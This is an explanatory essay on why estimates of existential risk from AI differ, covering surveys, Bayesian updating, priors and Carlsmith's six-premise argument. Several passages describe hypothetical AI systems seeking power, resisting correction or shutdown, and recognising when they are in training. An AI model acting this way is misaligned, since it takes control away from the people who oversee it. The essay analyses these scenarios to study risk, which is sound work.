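# Different Priors or Different Reasoning Steps: Finding the Source of Disagreement About AI Risk

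## What people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. People disagree widely about how likely this is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that answers in one of the largest surveys of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 100%. Such disagreement can come from what people believed before they met the argument, or from a step in the argument that some accept and others don't, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside.

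Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, have read the same written case that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and they read it with equal care. Ana now puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 20%, and Ben puts it at 1%.

Ben may have started with a lower estimate than Ana because he believes, on general grounds, that large changes come slowly and that societies recover from most shocks. In that case, he could find no fault in the argument, raise his estimate a good deal, and still finish at 1%. Or he may have started with the same estimate as Ana but doubted one step of the argument, such as the claim that AI systems would try to gain power.

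It matters which of these is right. If Ben rejects a step, Ana can ask which one, and they can look for evidence on that step alone. If he started lower, she could defend every step and they would still disagree, so they would do better to discuss how often and how quickly technologies have upended societies. Ana has reason to lower her own estimate if Ben has found a real flaw, but his lower starting point gives her reason to do so only if she thinks he had good grounds for it.

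### How far apart the estimates are

Ana's and Ben's estimates are both within the ordinary range for AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed these researchers since 2016, and in September 2026 it published a fourth round, with answers from December 2024. Its general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, which is higher because a minority gave very large figures. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Hanania, puts the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 25%. Ben's estimate is therefore at the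 25th percentile, and Ana's is a little below the 75th.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. People at the frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented among the respondents, as Portfolio notes, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. The answers also predate all developments in AI in 2025 and 2026. In the previous round, from 2023, the median answer to the general question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of those answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

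Lower figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). One question, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, concerned a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The Greek site Insider.gr, retelling a *Bloomberg* article, reports these medians from the spring of 2026:

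| Catastrophe by | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

The gap is much wider among people chosen for their disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

Some individual researchers give even higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without specifying a date, according to the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and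 experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80% by 2050. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a further group thought that nobody knows enough to give a number, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* gives that last group some support. It objects that these figures don't come from a validated model or method, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast that policymakers see. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to read a survey median as a measurement of the risk. It is a weaker objection to using numbers in a dispute. Ana's 20% and Ben's 1% may both be poor predictions and still show fairly accurately how far apart the two of them are.

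Asking language models can't settle the disagreement either. Kauk gave the 2023 survey question to 241 models and found that their answers varied far less than researchers' answers did. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models are probably reproducing their training data, including published expert polls.

### The standard argument in five steps

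There are many arguments for the risk. AI Impacts lists ten and puts first the one it calls "competent non-aligned agents", which is close to what most people mean by the case for AI risk. In plain sentences it goes like this:

1. People build AI systems that are more capable than humans at most things that matter.
2. These systems pursue goals, which means that they choose their own actions in order to bring some result about.
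3. The goals differ from ours, because nobody has worked out how to give a system goals that fit human welfare.
4. The systems gain power, since power helps with almost any goal and they are good at getting it.
5. We cannot correct them or switch them off, and so the future follows their goals at the expense of ours.

AI Impacts does not list the fifth step separately. It should be separate because a reader can accept the first four steps and still expect people to notice the problem and fix it in time.

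The objections on the same list differ in what they dispute. One is that AI systems may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans, which denies step 3. Another is that power takes many forms, so greater competence need not win out over every other form, which goes against step 4. A third is that the whole argument seems to apply to corporations too, which also pursue goals and outperform any single person, yet have not ended civilisation. Someone who raises this third objection claims that an argument of this shape proves too much, without saying which step is false, and leaves the other side to find the difference between a company and an AI system.

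Someone can reject the standard argument without giving a low estimate. The list also includes an argument from "catastrophic tools", in which AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and makes them available to more people. This argument doesn't require an AI system with goals of its own. Some of the more optimistic forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seem to think along these lines. According to Insider.gr, one of them wrote that the most likely routes to deaths on that scale would involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Ben could deny step 2 outright and still hold his 20% estimate because of this argument.

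### The terms, and how evidence moves a belief

A *credence* is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%, such as Ana's 20%. A *prior* is a person's credence before she takes a particular piece of evidence or argument into account, so it is always relative to that evidence or argument. The 20% that Ana holds after reading the case will be her prior for whatever she reads next.

A *premise* is a claim that someone making an argument takes as given. An *inference step* is the move from premises or evidence to a conclusion. The premises of another argument from the AI Impacts list are that humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, and that AI will be like a new species with abilities superior to ours. The conclusion is that AI will dominate us. A critic may attack the first premise by replying that humans owe their position more to culture and accumulated knowledge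 than to individual brainpower. Or he may grant both premises but attack the inference from greater ability to a disastrous end, by pointing out that powerful countries have mostly not wiped out weaker ones and that most colonies became independent. Ben can likewise deny what a step in the five-step argument asserts, or deny that it follows from the steps before it.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 has no bearing on the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it.

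Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, connects these quantities. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. A credence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior odds are the odds after the evidence has come in.

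Suppose a woman wants to know whether her neighbour is at home. He is in about one evening in four, so her prior odds are 1 to 3. She sees that his kitchen light is on. The light is on nine evenings out of ten when he is in, and three out of ten when he is out, because he forgets to turn it off. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3. Multiplying her prior odds by 3 gives 3 to 3, so she now thinks it 50% likely that he is in.

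Her husband trusts the light as much as she does, but he had thought the neighbour was in only one evening in ten. His odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a credence of 25%. Their daughter agrees with her mother that the neighbour is in one evening in four, but she believes the light runs on a timer, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and she stays at 25%. Nobody could tell from these identical answers that the father differs from the mother in his prior and the daughter differs from her in the likelihood ratio.

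Ana's odds of 1 to 4 are about 25 times Ben's odds of 1 to 99. That factor may come entirely from their priors, entirely from the weight they give the case they read, or from both. For example, a fivefold difference in priors and a fivefold difference in likelihood ratios multiply to 25.

One way to treat an argument for AI risk as evidence is to ask how many times more likely it is that someone could make a case this good if the danger were real than if it were not. A reader who thinks clever people can argue persuasively for almost anything will put that ratio near 1, even if he can't find a flaw in the case.

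A reader also cannot give each of the ten arguments on the list a likelihood ratio and multiply the ratios together. AI Impacts says that its arguments often concern the same scenario or rest on the same evidence, so multiplying their ratios would count the same consideration several times. In the discussion beneath the list, one commenter warned against asking people for likelihood ratios because the ratios are not independent.

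### Other reasons why estimates differ

Priors and steps do not account for everything.

People may have *different information*. On the common prior assumption, rational people with the same information would hold the same credences, so if Ana and Ben are both rational, only a difference in information could divide them. A little evidence suggests that exposure matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion on the danger of AI. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The numbers are tiny, the audience chose to come, and Soares gave the talk himself. Newcomers who changed their estimates may have been responding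 to a persuasive speaker as much as to new information.

*Definitions* also differ, so people can give different probabilities without disagreeing about what will happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from literal extinction, because a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor. If Ana counts collapse and Ben counts only extinction, their 20% and 1% could describe the same expectations. Published figures vary for this reason too. In the study reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. A million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses were enough to count as catastrophic, so this result need not conflict with the 0.3% in the table above.

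The wording of a question affects people's answers even when the outcome it describes stays roughly the same. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was asked. The conditions attached to a question also affect the answers. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 could assume that governments would step in.

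Finally, people hold different *values*. They may foresee the same future but disagree about whether it is a catastrophe, or agree on the odds but disagree about whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers said a faster pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said a slower pace and 29% said the current one, according to Portfolio. Some of that split must reflect different estimates of the risk, but two researchers who both put it at 10% could easily have given opposite answers.

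## Disagreement that comes from different background beliefs

Even if Ben accepts every step of the five-step argument, a lower prior can leave him at 1% while Ana is at 20%.

People use the word "prior" in two ways. In Bayes' rule, it is a number, such as Ben's credence before he reads the next article about AI. In conversation, "my priors" usually means all the background beliefs a person brings to the subject, including how fast they think the world changes, how much they trust governments and long arguments, and which episodes in history AI reminds them of. Ben's credence comes from beliefs like these.

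Confusing the number with the beliefs behind it does some harm, because "we just have different priors" sounds like the end of a conversation that could usually continue. The husband who thought his neighbour was at home one evening in ten had a reason for that figure, and so did his wife, who thought it was one in four. Perhaps he glances at the driveway when he comes home at six, and she looks out at nine. Once they compare what they have seen, they may well agree.

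Ben's belief that large changes come slowly also has a history, whether he took it from books or from twenty years at a firm that never managed to replace its accounting software. Since the posterior odds after one piece of evidence are the prior odds for the next, his odds today are

current odds = original odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

with a likelihood ratio for each thing he has learned that bears on the question, given what he knew already. Ana can challenge any of those ratios, or tell him about evidence that he missed.

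This unpacking eventually stops. One reason is that Ben has forgotten most of the hundreds of cases behind his sense of how the world works, so he can give Ana examples but not the calculation. Another is that the original odds come before any evidence. A common proposal is that simpler hypotheses should start out more probable, but how simple a hypothesis looks depends on the language used to state it.

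The essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* works this out for an ideal reasoner who writes each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its starting probability for every extra binary digit. Its example is a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable about an asteroid. A good outcome might take fewer digits to describe than doom in a programming language built around surgery, but more in one built around the asteroid. Ana's odds are about 25 times Ben's, and a difference of five binary digits changes the odds by a factor of 32, so a slight difference in language could produce their whole disagreement. They could not settle which language to use by appealing to simplicity. Philosophers dispute whether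 two people can both be rational if they differ in this way.

### What shared evidence does to the gap

Suppose Ana and Ben now see a new piece of evidence, and both think it is ten times more probable if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't. Ana's odds go from 1:4 to 10:4, a credence of about 71%. Ben's go from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 62, and an onlooker would probably conclude, wrongly, that they had interpreted the evidence differently.

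Logarithms show what has stayed the same. They turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into an addition:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

If we write this once for Ana and once for Ben and subtract, the likelihood ratio appears in both lines and cancels:

log(Ana's posterior odds) − log(Ben's posterior odds) = log(Ana's prior odds) − log(Ben's prior odds)

The difference between their log odds (base 10) is log(99/4), or about 1.39. Sharing more evidence doesn't change this difference, as long as they agree on how strong the evidence is.

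| Combined likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence yet) | 20% | 1% | 19 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 9.2% | 62 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 96.2% | 50.3% | 46 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 91.0% | 9 | 1.39 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 99.0% | 1 | 1.39 |

The bottom of this table shows what people mean when they say that evidence "swamps" or "washes out" a prior. The log-odds gap never closes, but it stops mattering because both people are nearly certain. Reassuring evidence makes the gap hard to notice much sooner. A ratio of one tenth would take Ana to 2.4% and Ben to 0.1%, and they would seem to roughly agree.

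Ben needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 to reach the point where Ana started. That is a lot, but perhaps less than it sounds, because three independent clues as strong as the neighbour's kitchen light, each with a ratio of 3, multiply to 27. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group was at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, which is about a 200-fold difference in odds.

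Percentages are particularly misleading near zero. Ben's 1% may just be his way of saying that he can't rule out a catastrophe. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes this habit of assuming that a precedent for some disaster guarantees at least a 1% or 5% chance of an unprecedented one that is orders of magnitude larger. If Ben gave up that floor and lowered his estimate to 0.01%, it would change by only about one percentage point. But his odds would fall about a hundredfold, and he would then need a ratio of about 2,500 to reach Ana's 20%.

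### The beliefs behind the numbers

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the one in question. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study started from different reference classes. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents.

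Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for small samples, turns a reference class into a probability. If something has happened s times in n cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Say Ben counts 98 major technologies, none of which has destroyed civilisation, so his estimate for AI is 1/100, or 1%. Ana counts only the technologies that were powerful enough to have done it and finds three, so her estimate is 1/5, or 20%. They use the same formula and agree about every event in history, but differ over which technologies to count.

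Ana could also start from past cases in which a more capable species arrived. If she thinks that 40% of these arrivals ended in disaster for the less capable species, and that there is a 50% chance that AI is relevantly similar, she gets 20% again. Ben could accept her 40% and still arrive at 1% if he thinks the chance that AI is relevantly similar is only 2.5%. They could then discuss how similar the cases are. For instance, people design AI systems and train them for human purposes, whereas humans were not designed to benefit other species, such as mammoths.

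*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives a reason not to rely on stories about the future. Most are far too specific to be probable, and they have short, simple chains of causation, whereas real events have many causes. I think this favours starting from some reference class, but it doesn't favour Ben's over Ana's.

Beliefs about the usual *speed of change* matter just as much. Both groups surveyed by Rosenberg and colleagues thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

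Suppose Ana holds the earlier date and Ben the later one. If each date is the point by which displacement is 50% likely, and the chance is the same every year from 2023, when the groups answered, then the chance of displacement before 2100 is about 91% for Ana and 12% for Ben. If both think displacement would have a 22% chance of causing a catastrophe, Ana's estimate is 20% and Ben's is 2.6%. The dates alone account for about 70% of the log-odds gap between them, even though they agree on how dangerous such AI would be.

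Someone can expect fast change and still not worry much about AI. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, the economist Robin Hanson expects change to accelerate even without AI, and human values to change greatly. Yet he thinks too many unlikely factors would have to coincide for an early apocalypse to happen. Part of the disagreement seems to come from his view of institutions, since he credits law and competition, rather than goodwill, with keeping the peace among people and powerful organisations. In a 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he also expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late.

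Small differences in this kind of trust lead to large differences in estimated risk. For example, there might be ten occasions this century on which an AI system would cause a catastrophe unless some institution stopped it. If institutions succeed 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If they succeed 97.8% of the time, it is about 20%. If Ben believed the first rate and Ana the second, both would think that institutions nearly always cope, and nobody's experience of governments and companies is detailed enough to tell the two rates apart. The calculation assumes that the occasions are independent, which is doubtful. Near misses tend to make people more careful, which supports Ben's lower estimate, but later systems may be harder to stop, which supports Ana's higher one.

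Disagreement can also come from the *burden of proof*. A commenter on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that sceptics can point to the historical record. For example, no highly deadly technology has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has been automated enough to sustain itself. The concerned side predicts a break with that record, so it has to supply a model that explains why. Another commenter replied that this doesn't excuse the concerned side, because positions that are hard to argue for are usually less likely to be true.

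When neither side has convinced someone, their estimate of AI risk depends on where they place the burden of proof. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one face and might have one on three others. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably answer 1/6, but if asked whether a star could come up, you might answer 4/6. The paper argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so a single probability may not be the best way to express what someone thinks. Someone who puts the burden of proof on the worried side will tend to give a figure like the 1/6, which counts only what the evidence positively supports, while someone who puts it on the other side will tend towards the 4/6, which counts everything the evidence doesn't rule out.

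Ben should avoid counting the record twice, though. If he started at 1:99 because there have been no past catastrophes, his prior already reflects that record, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 25 should move him to about 20%. If he stays at 1% because nothing like this has ever happened, he is using the same fact again.

These background beliefs often occur together. After more than a dozen conversations about AI risk, Hanson concluded that the best single explanation for people's views was how strongly they favour humans over AIs. He says people who favour humans more strongly expect humans to change more slowly, give goodwill more credit for peace and expect AIs to have worse motives. His evidence is that these views go together, and he grants that the causation may run both ways. One reader suggested instead that worried people may doubt that AI systems would have values at all,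 and so see them as closer to runaway machinery than to a rival tribe. That explanation would fit the same set of views.

### Can evidence swamp the priors?

People who argue about AI sometimes suspect that their arguments make little difference and that most of their disagreement comes from different priors. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* defends a strong version of this view. It contrasts AI with an asteroid. Astronomers may start with different opinions about an impact, but observations of orbits bear directly on the question and bring their estimates together, even if nobody has ever seen such an impact. With AI, another year without a catastrophe fits equally well with a theory that disaster will come later and a theory that it will never come. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so Ana and Ben stay in the top row of the table.

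The essay adds that some evidence will push people in opposite directions. Its example is a new AI model that finds a great many unknown security holes in software. Ana might see a dangerous capability, and Ben might see a tool that lets defenders fix the holes first. The essay therefore treats the log-odds gap as a random walk, which some evidence narrows and some widens. If each piece changes the gap by a fixed step, and a share p of the pieces widens it, the average number of pieces needed to close it is

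gap ÷ (step × (1 − 2p)), for p below one half

With a gap of 1.39 and a step of 0.1, Ana and Ben would need about 14 pieces to agree if every one narrowed the gap. They would need about 70 if 40% widened it, and about 700 if 49% did. If more than half widened it, they would probably never agree.

A commenter objected by imagining intelligent aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor, but who now see one the size of the Moon heading straight for it. They would be foolish to call their chance of extinction unknowable, since they can infer a great deal from physics and geology. The commenter thinks the same is true of AI, because people who argue about it appeal to models of algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and the everyday world contains more than enough evidence about such things for an ideal reasoner to outweigh any prior. The essay's author answered that the aliens already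 know how meteors work, whereas people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI, and more data won't help if both sides' theories predict all of it.

The essay's first argument works only if rival theories agree about nearly everything observable before a catastrophe, not just the lack of one so far. That seems too strong, because beliefs about the speed of change and the quality of institutions have checkable consequences, such as how quickly firms adopt AI and how early regulators catch dangerous behaviour. In the example with the two dates, evidence that moved Ben from 2450 to 2045 would raise his estimate from 2.6% to 20% without any catastrophe. The author replies that theories are modular, so Ben could give up the part about speed and keep his conclusion by trusting institutions more. Ana could then ask what supports that extra trust, and if Ben has no answer, his low estimate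 never depended much on speed.

For the commenter to be right, relevant evidence must exist, it must be strong enough in total, and people must roughly agree on which way it points. Weak clues can add up. Fifty independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, would move Ben from 1% to about 54%. But clues about AI are seldom independent, and Ana and Ben may have only an evening to discuss them, whereas the commenter's ideal reasoner has unlimited patience. Ana and Ben could therefore disagree for the rest of their lives even if the evidence is sufficient in principle.

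Some low estimates may reflect missing information rather than a settled prior. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But this could also be because people who already think the risk is small have less reason to read about it.

The security holes example doesn't fit the claim about priors very well either. If the news makes Ana more worried and Ben less worried, they have given the same evidence different likelihood ratios. Their background beliefs may explain why, so they disagree because of their "priors" in the conversational sense. In the Bayes' rule sense, they disagree about an inference, and they could do so even if they had started with the same credence.

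## Disagreement about a step in the argument

Suppose Ana and Ben had the same credence in an AI catastrophe before they read the argument for it, and the argument moved Ana to 20% but left Ben at 1%. Ben must find the argument weaker than Ana does. But if he says "I don't accept that step", he could mean at least four things, and Ana would have to answer each one differently.

### Four ways to reject a step

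Ben may think a step is *invalid*, meaning that its premises could be true while its conclusion is false. For example, one argument on the AI Impacts list starts from the fact that developers don't design the inner workings of today's AI systems. They adjust a system repeatedly until it behaves as they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms inside it. Another premise is that systems nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted consequences. If Ana inferred that AI systems will probably have such consequences, Ben could accept both premises and still reject her conclusion, because something can become twice as likely and remain very unlikely. To show that the step is invalid, he only has to describe a possible case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, even if he doesn't believe things will turn out that way.

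A step may also need an *implicit premise*, which the speaker relies on but doesn't state. AI Impacts lists an argument that AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions, and that people will therefore probably leave most decisions to them. This assumes that people give decisions to whoever makes them best, but often they don't. Many countries let twelve untrained citizens decide whether someone is guilty of murder, although any judge has more experience. The argument also assumes that whoever makes the decisions holds the power. The list includes the objection that people already own software that is far superior to them and makes many decisions on their behalf without seeming to disempower them.

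Strictly speaking, a step with an implicit premise is invalid until someone adds the premise. If Ana left the premise out because it seemed obvious, she can state and defend it, but she should give up the step if no believable premise would fill the gap.

Most steps in the debate about AI are only meant to make a conclusion more probable, so people can also disagree about a step's *strength*. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a long report on the standard argument, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, responded to it in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They disagreed about whether a serious AI accident would lead society to take proper precautions. Soares called the coronavirus pandemic a 10-trillion-dollar warning and predicted that governments still wouldn't stop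 dangerous research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thought the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, was instructive too. They differed over how much evidence the response to one disaster provides about the response to another, and neither made a logical mistake.

Finally, Ben may think that the argument has the wrong structure. Every step in a chain has to hold, but if there are several routes to a catastrophe, one is enough. Three independent claims with a probability of 50% each give a 12.5% chance of catastrophe if they form a chain, but 87.5% if each is a separate route. The argument from catastrophic tools describes a different route from the standard argument. So does another argument on the AI Impacts list, in which AI intensifies competition between companies or armies until it produces a result that none of them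 wanted.

The opposite mistake is to count routes as separate when they share a step. Suppose three routes to catastrophe all require AI to become far more capable than humans this century, which Ben thinks is 20% likely. Suppose also that each route would then have an independent 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, so each has a 10% chance overall. Treating the routes as independent gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The right answer is 20% × (1 − 0.5³), or 17.5%, because none of the routes can lead to catastrophe if AI doesn't become that capable this century.

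### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a credence for each premise of a case much like the five-step argument. It concerns what he calls APS systems, short for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. His premises concern the period up to 2070:

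| Premise | Carlsmith's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
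| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence is conditional, which means that it assumes all the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5 is therefore not Carlsmith's credence that AI will disempower humanity. It is his credence that this would happen if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. The chain rule of probability lets him multiply credences of this kind:

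P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

He rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, for example because someone built the systems out of scientific curiosity and without any strong incentive.

His doubts about the premises have little in common. He doubts premise 2 because collections of specialised tools might do most of the work without strategic planning. On premise 3, he thinks training may remove most power-seeking, and testing may expose much of what remains before anyone uses the system. On premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, so people might still regain control. Someone who shares only one of these doubts will reach a much higher estimate. For example, a reader who agrees with his 40% for premise 3 but is certain of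 the other five premises gets 40%.

Carlsmith calls his credences unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so he could get both Ben's estimate and Ana's from the same argument. In May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

### Does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

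Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is far too low. His quick figures for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%, and he suspected that even this was an underestimate. They disagree partly about AI itself, since Soares expects powerful systems sooner than Carlsmith does and expects people to handle them worse.

But Soares also objects to the method. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying n such probabilities gives an answer close to 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this habit, which he calls the multi-stage fallacy.

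Multiplying the credences is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, but people find it hard to imagine having learned that those steps came true. Suppose that all six steps depend on how competently the world handles AI, and that Ben thinks good and bad handling are equally likely. Each step has a 90% chance if the handling is bad and a 30% chance if it is good. The average is 60%, so Ben raises 60% to the sixth power and gets 4.7%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is about 27%. Ben has overlooked that each step that comes true is evidence of bad handling. His credence should be 60% for the first step, but 75% for the second given the first, 84% for the third given the first two, and about 90% for the last given all the others.

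Carlsmith accepted some of this. He told Soares that he had been thinking of revising premise 5, because the worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may mostly be the ones in which it goes on to disempower everyone. Doubling his credence in that premise to 80% would double his overall estimate to about 10%. But he also thought some premises were largely unrelated, such as how soon people can build APS systems and how hard it is to make them safe.

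His main reply was that an argument with too few steps can also mislead, because it hides how many things have to be true. He gave the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone assessing this prediction should consider each event separately. In his view, the skill lies in dividing an argument where it actually depends on separate claims.

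People can reasonably divide the same argument into different steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses claims close to Carlsmith's, but adds a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. If Ben doubts this, he can give that claim a lower credence, whereas with Carlsmith's list he would have to remember to lower one of the other credences.

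But adding too many steps can make the final estimate too low. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"* pointed out that someone could invent dozens of nearly certain conditions, for example, that the vacuum of space has not decayed and destroyed the universe. If people were too modest to assign any of them more than 99%, ten such conditions would reduce the final estimate by about a tenth.

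Soares's remedy is to write out a chain for survival as well. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take that problem seriously and are competent to solve it. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions aren't met, so a chain for survival can leave out some ways to survive, just as a chain for catastrophe can leave out some ways to fail. If Ben gave the same three probabilities but thought there was a 30% chance of survival when at least one condition was missing, his total would rise to about 46%.

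Soares's objection is a good reason to distrust a low estimate that comes from a long chain of premises, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This is weak support for his estimate, since he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, but the method requires that consistency. A step with a credence of 40% can be split into two steps at 80% and 50% without changing the product. If Ben's estimate changes whenever someone splits or merges his steps, he hasn't yet worked out what he thinks.

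### How small differences add up

Now suppose that the steps don't share a hidden cause, so that Ben's 60% really is his conditional credence at every step, while Ana's is 90%. Both raise their credence to the sixth power:

| Credence in each of six steps | Credence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 95% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 53.1% |
| 80% | 26.2% |
| 70% | 11.8% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

If Ana and Ben went through the argument together, Ben would say that each of the six steps was probably right, yet he would finish below 5% and Ana would finish at 53%. Her odds would be about 23 times his, close to the factor of 25 between the odds for their actual estimates of 20% and 1%. To reach those estimates through six equal steps, Ana would need a credence of about 76% in each step and Ben about 46%.

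Ana and Ben might never have disagreed sharply about anything, even though someone who heard only their final figures would probably guess that they had started from very different views of the world. Carlsmith explained his disagreement with Soares in roughly this way. He gives more weight to the optimistic answer on many separate questions, so he has real doubts about several premises that Soares puts above 90%, and "this adds up".

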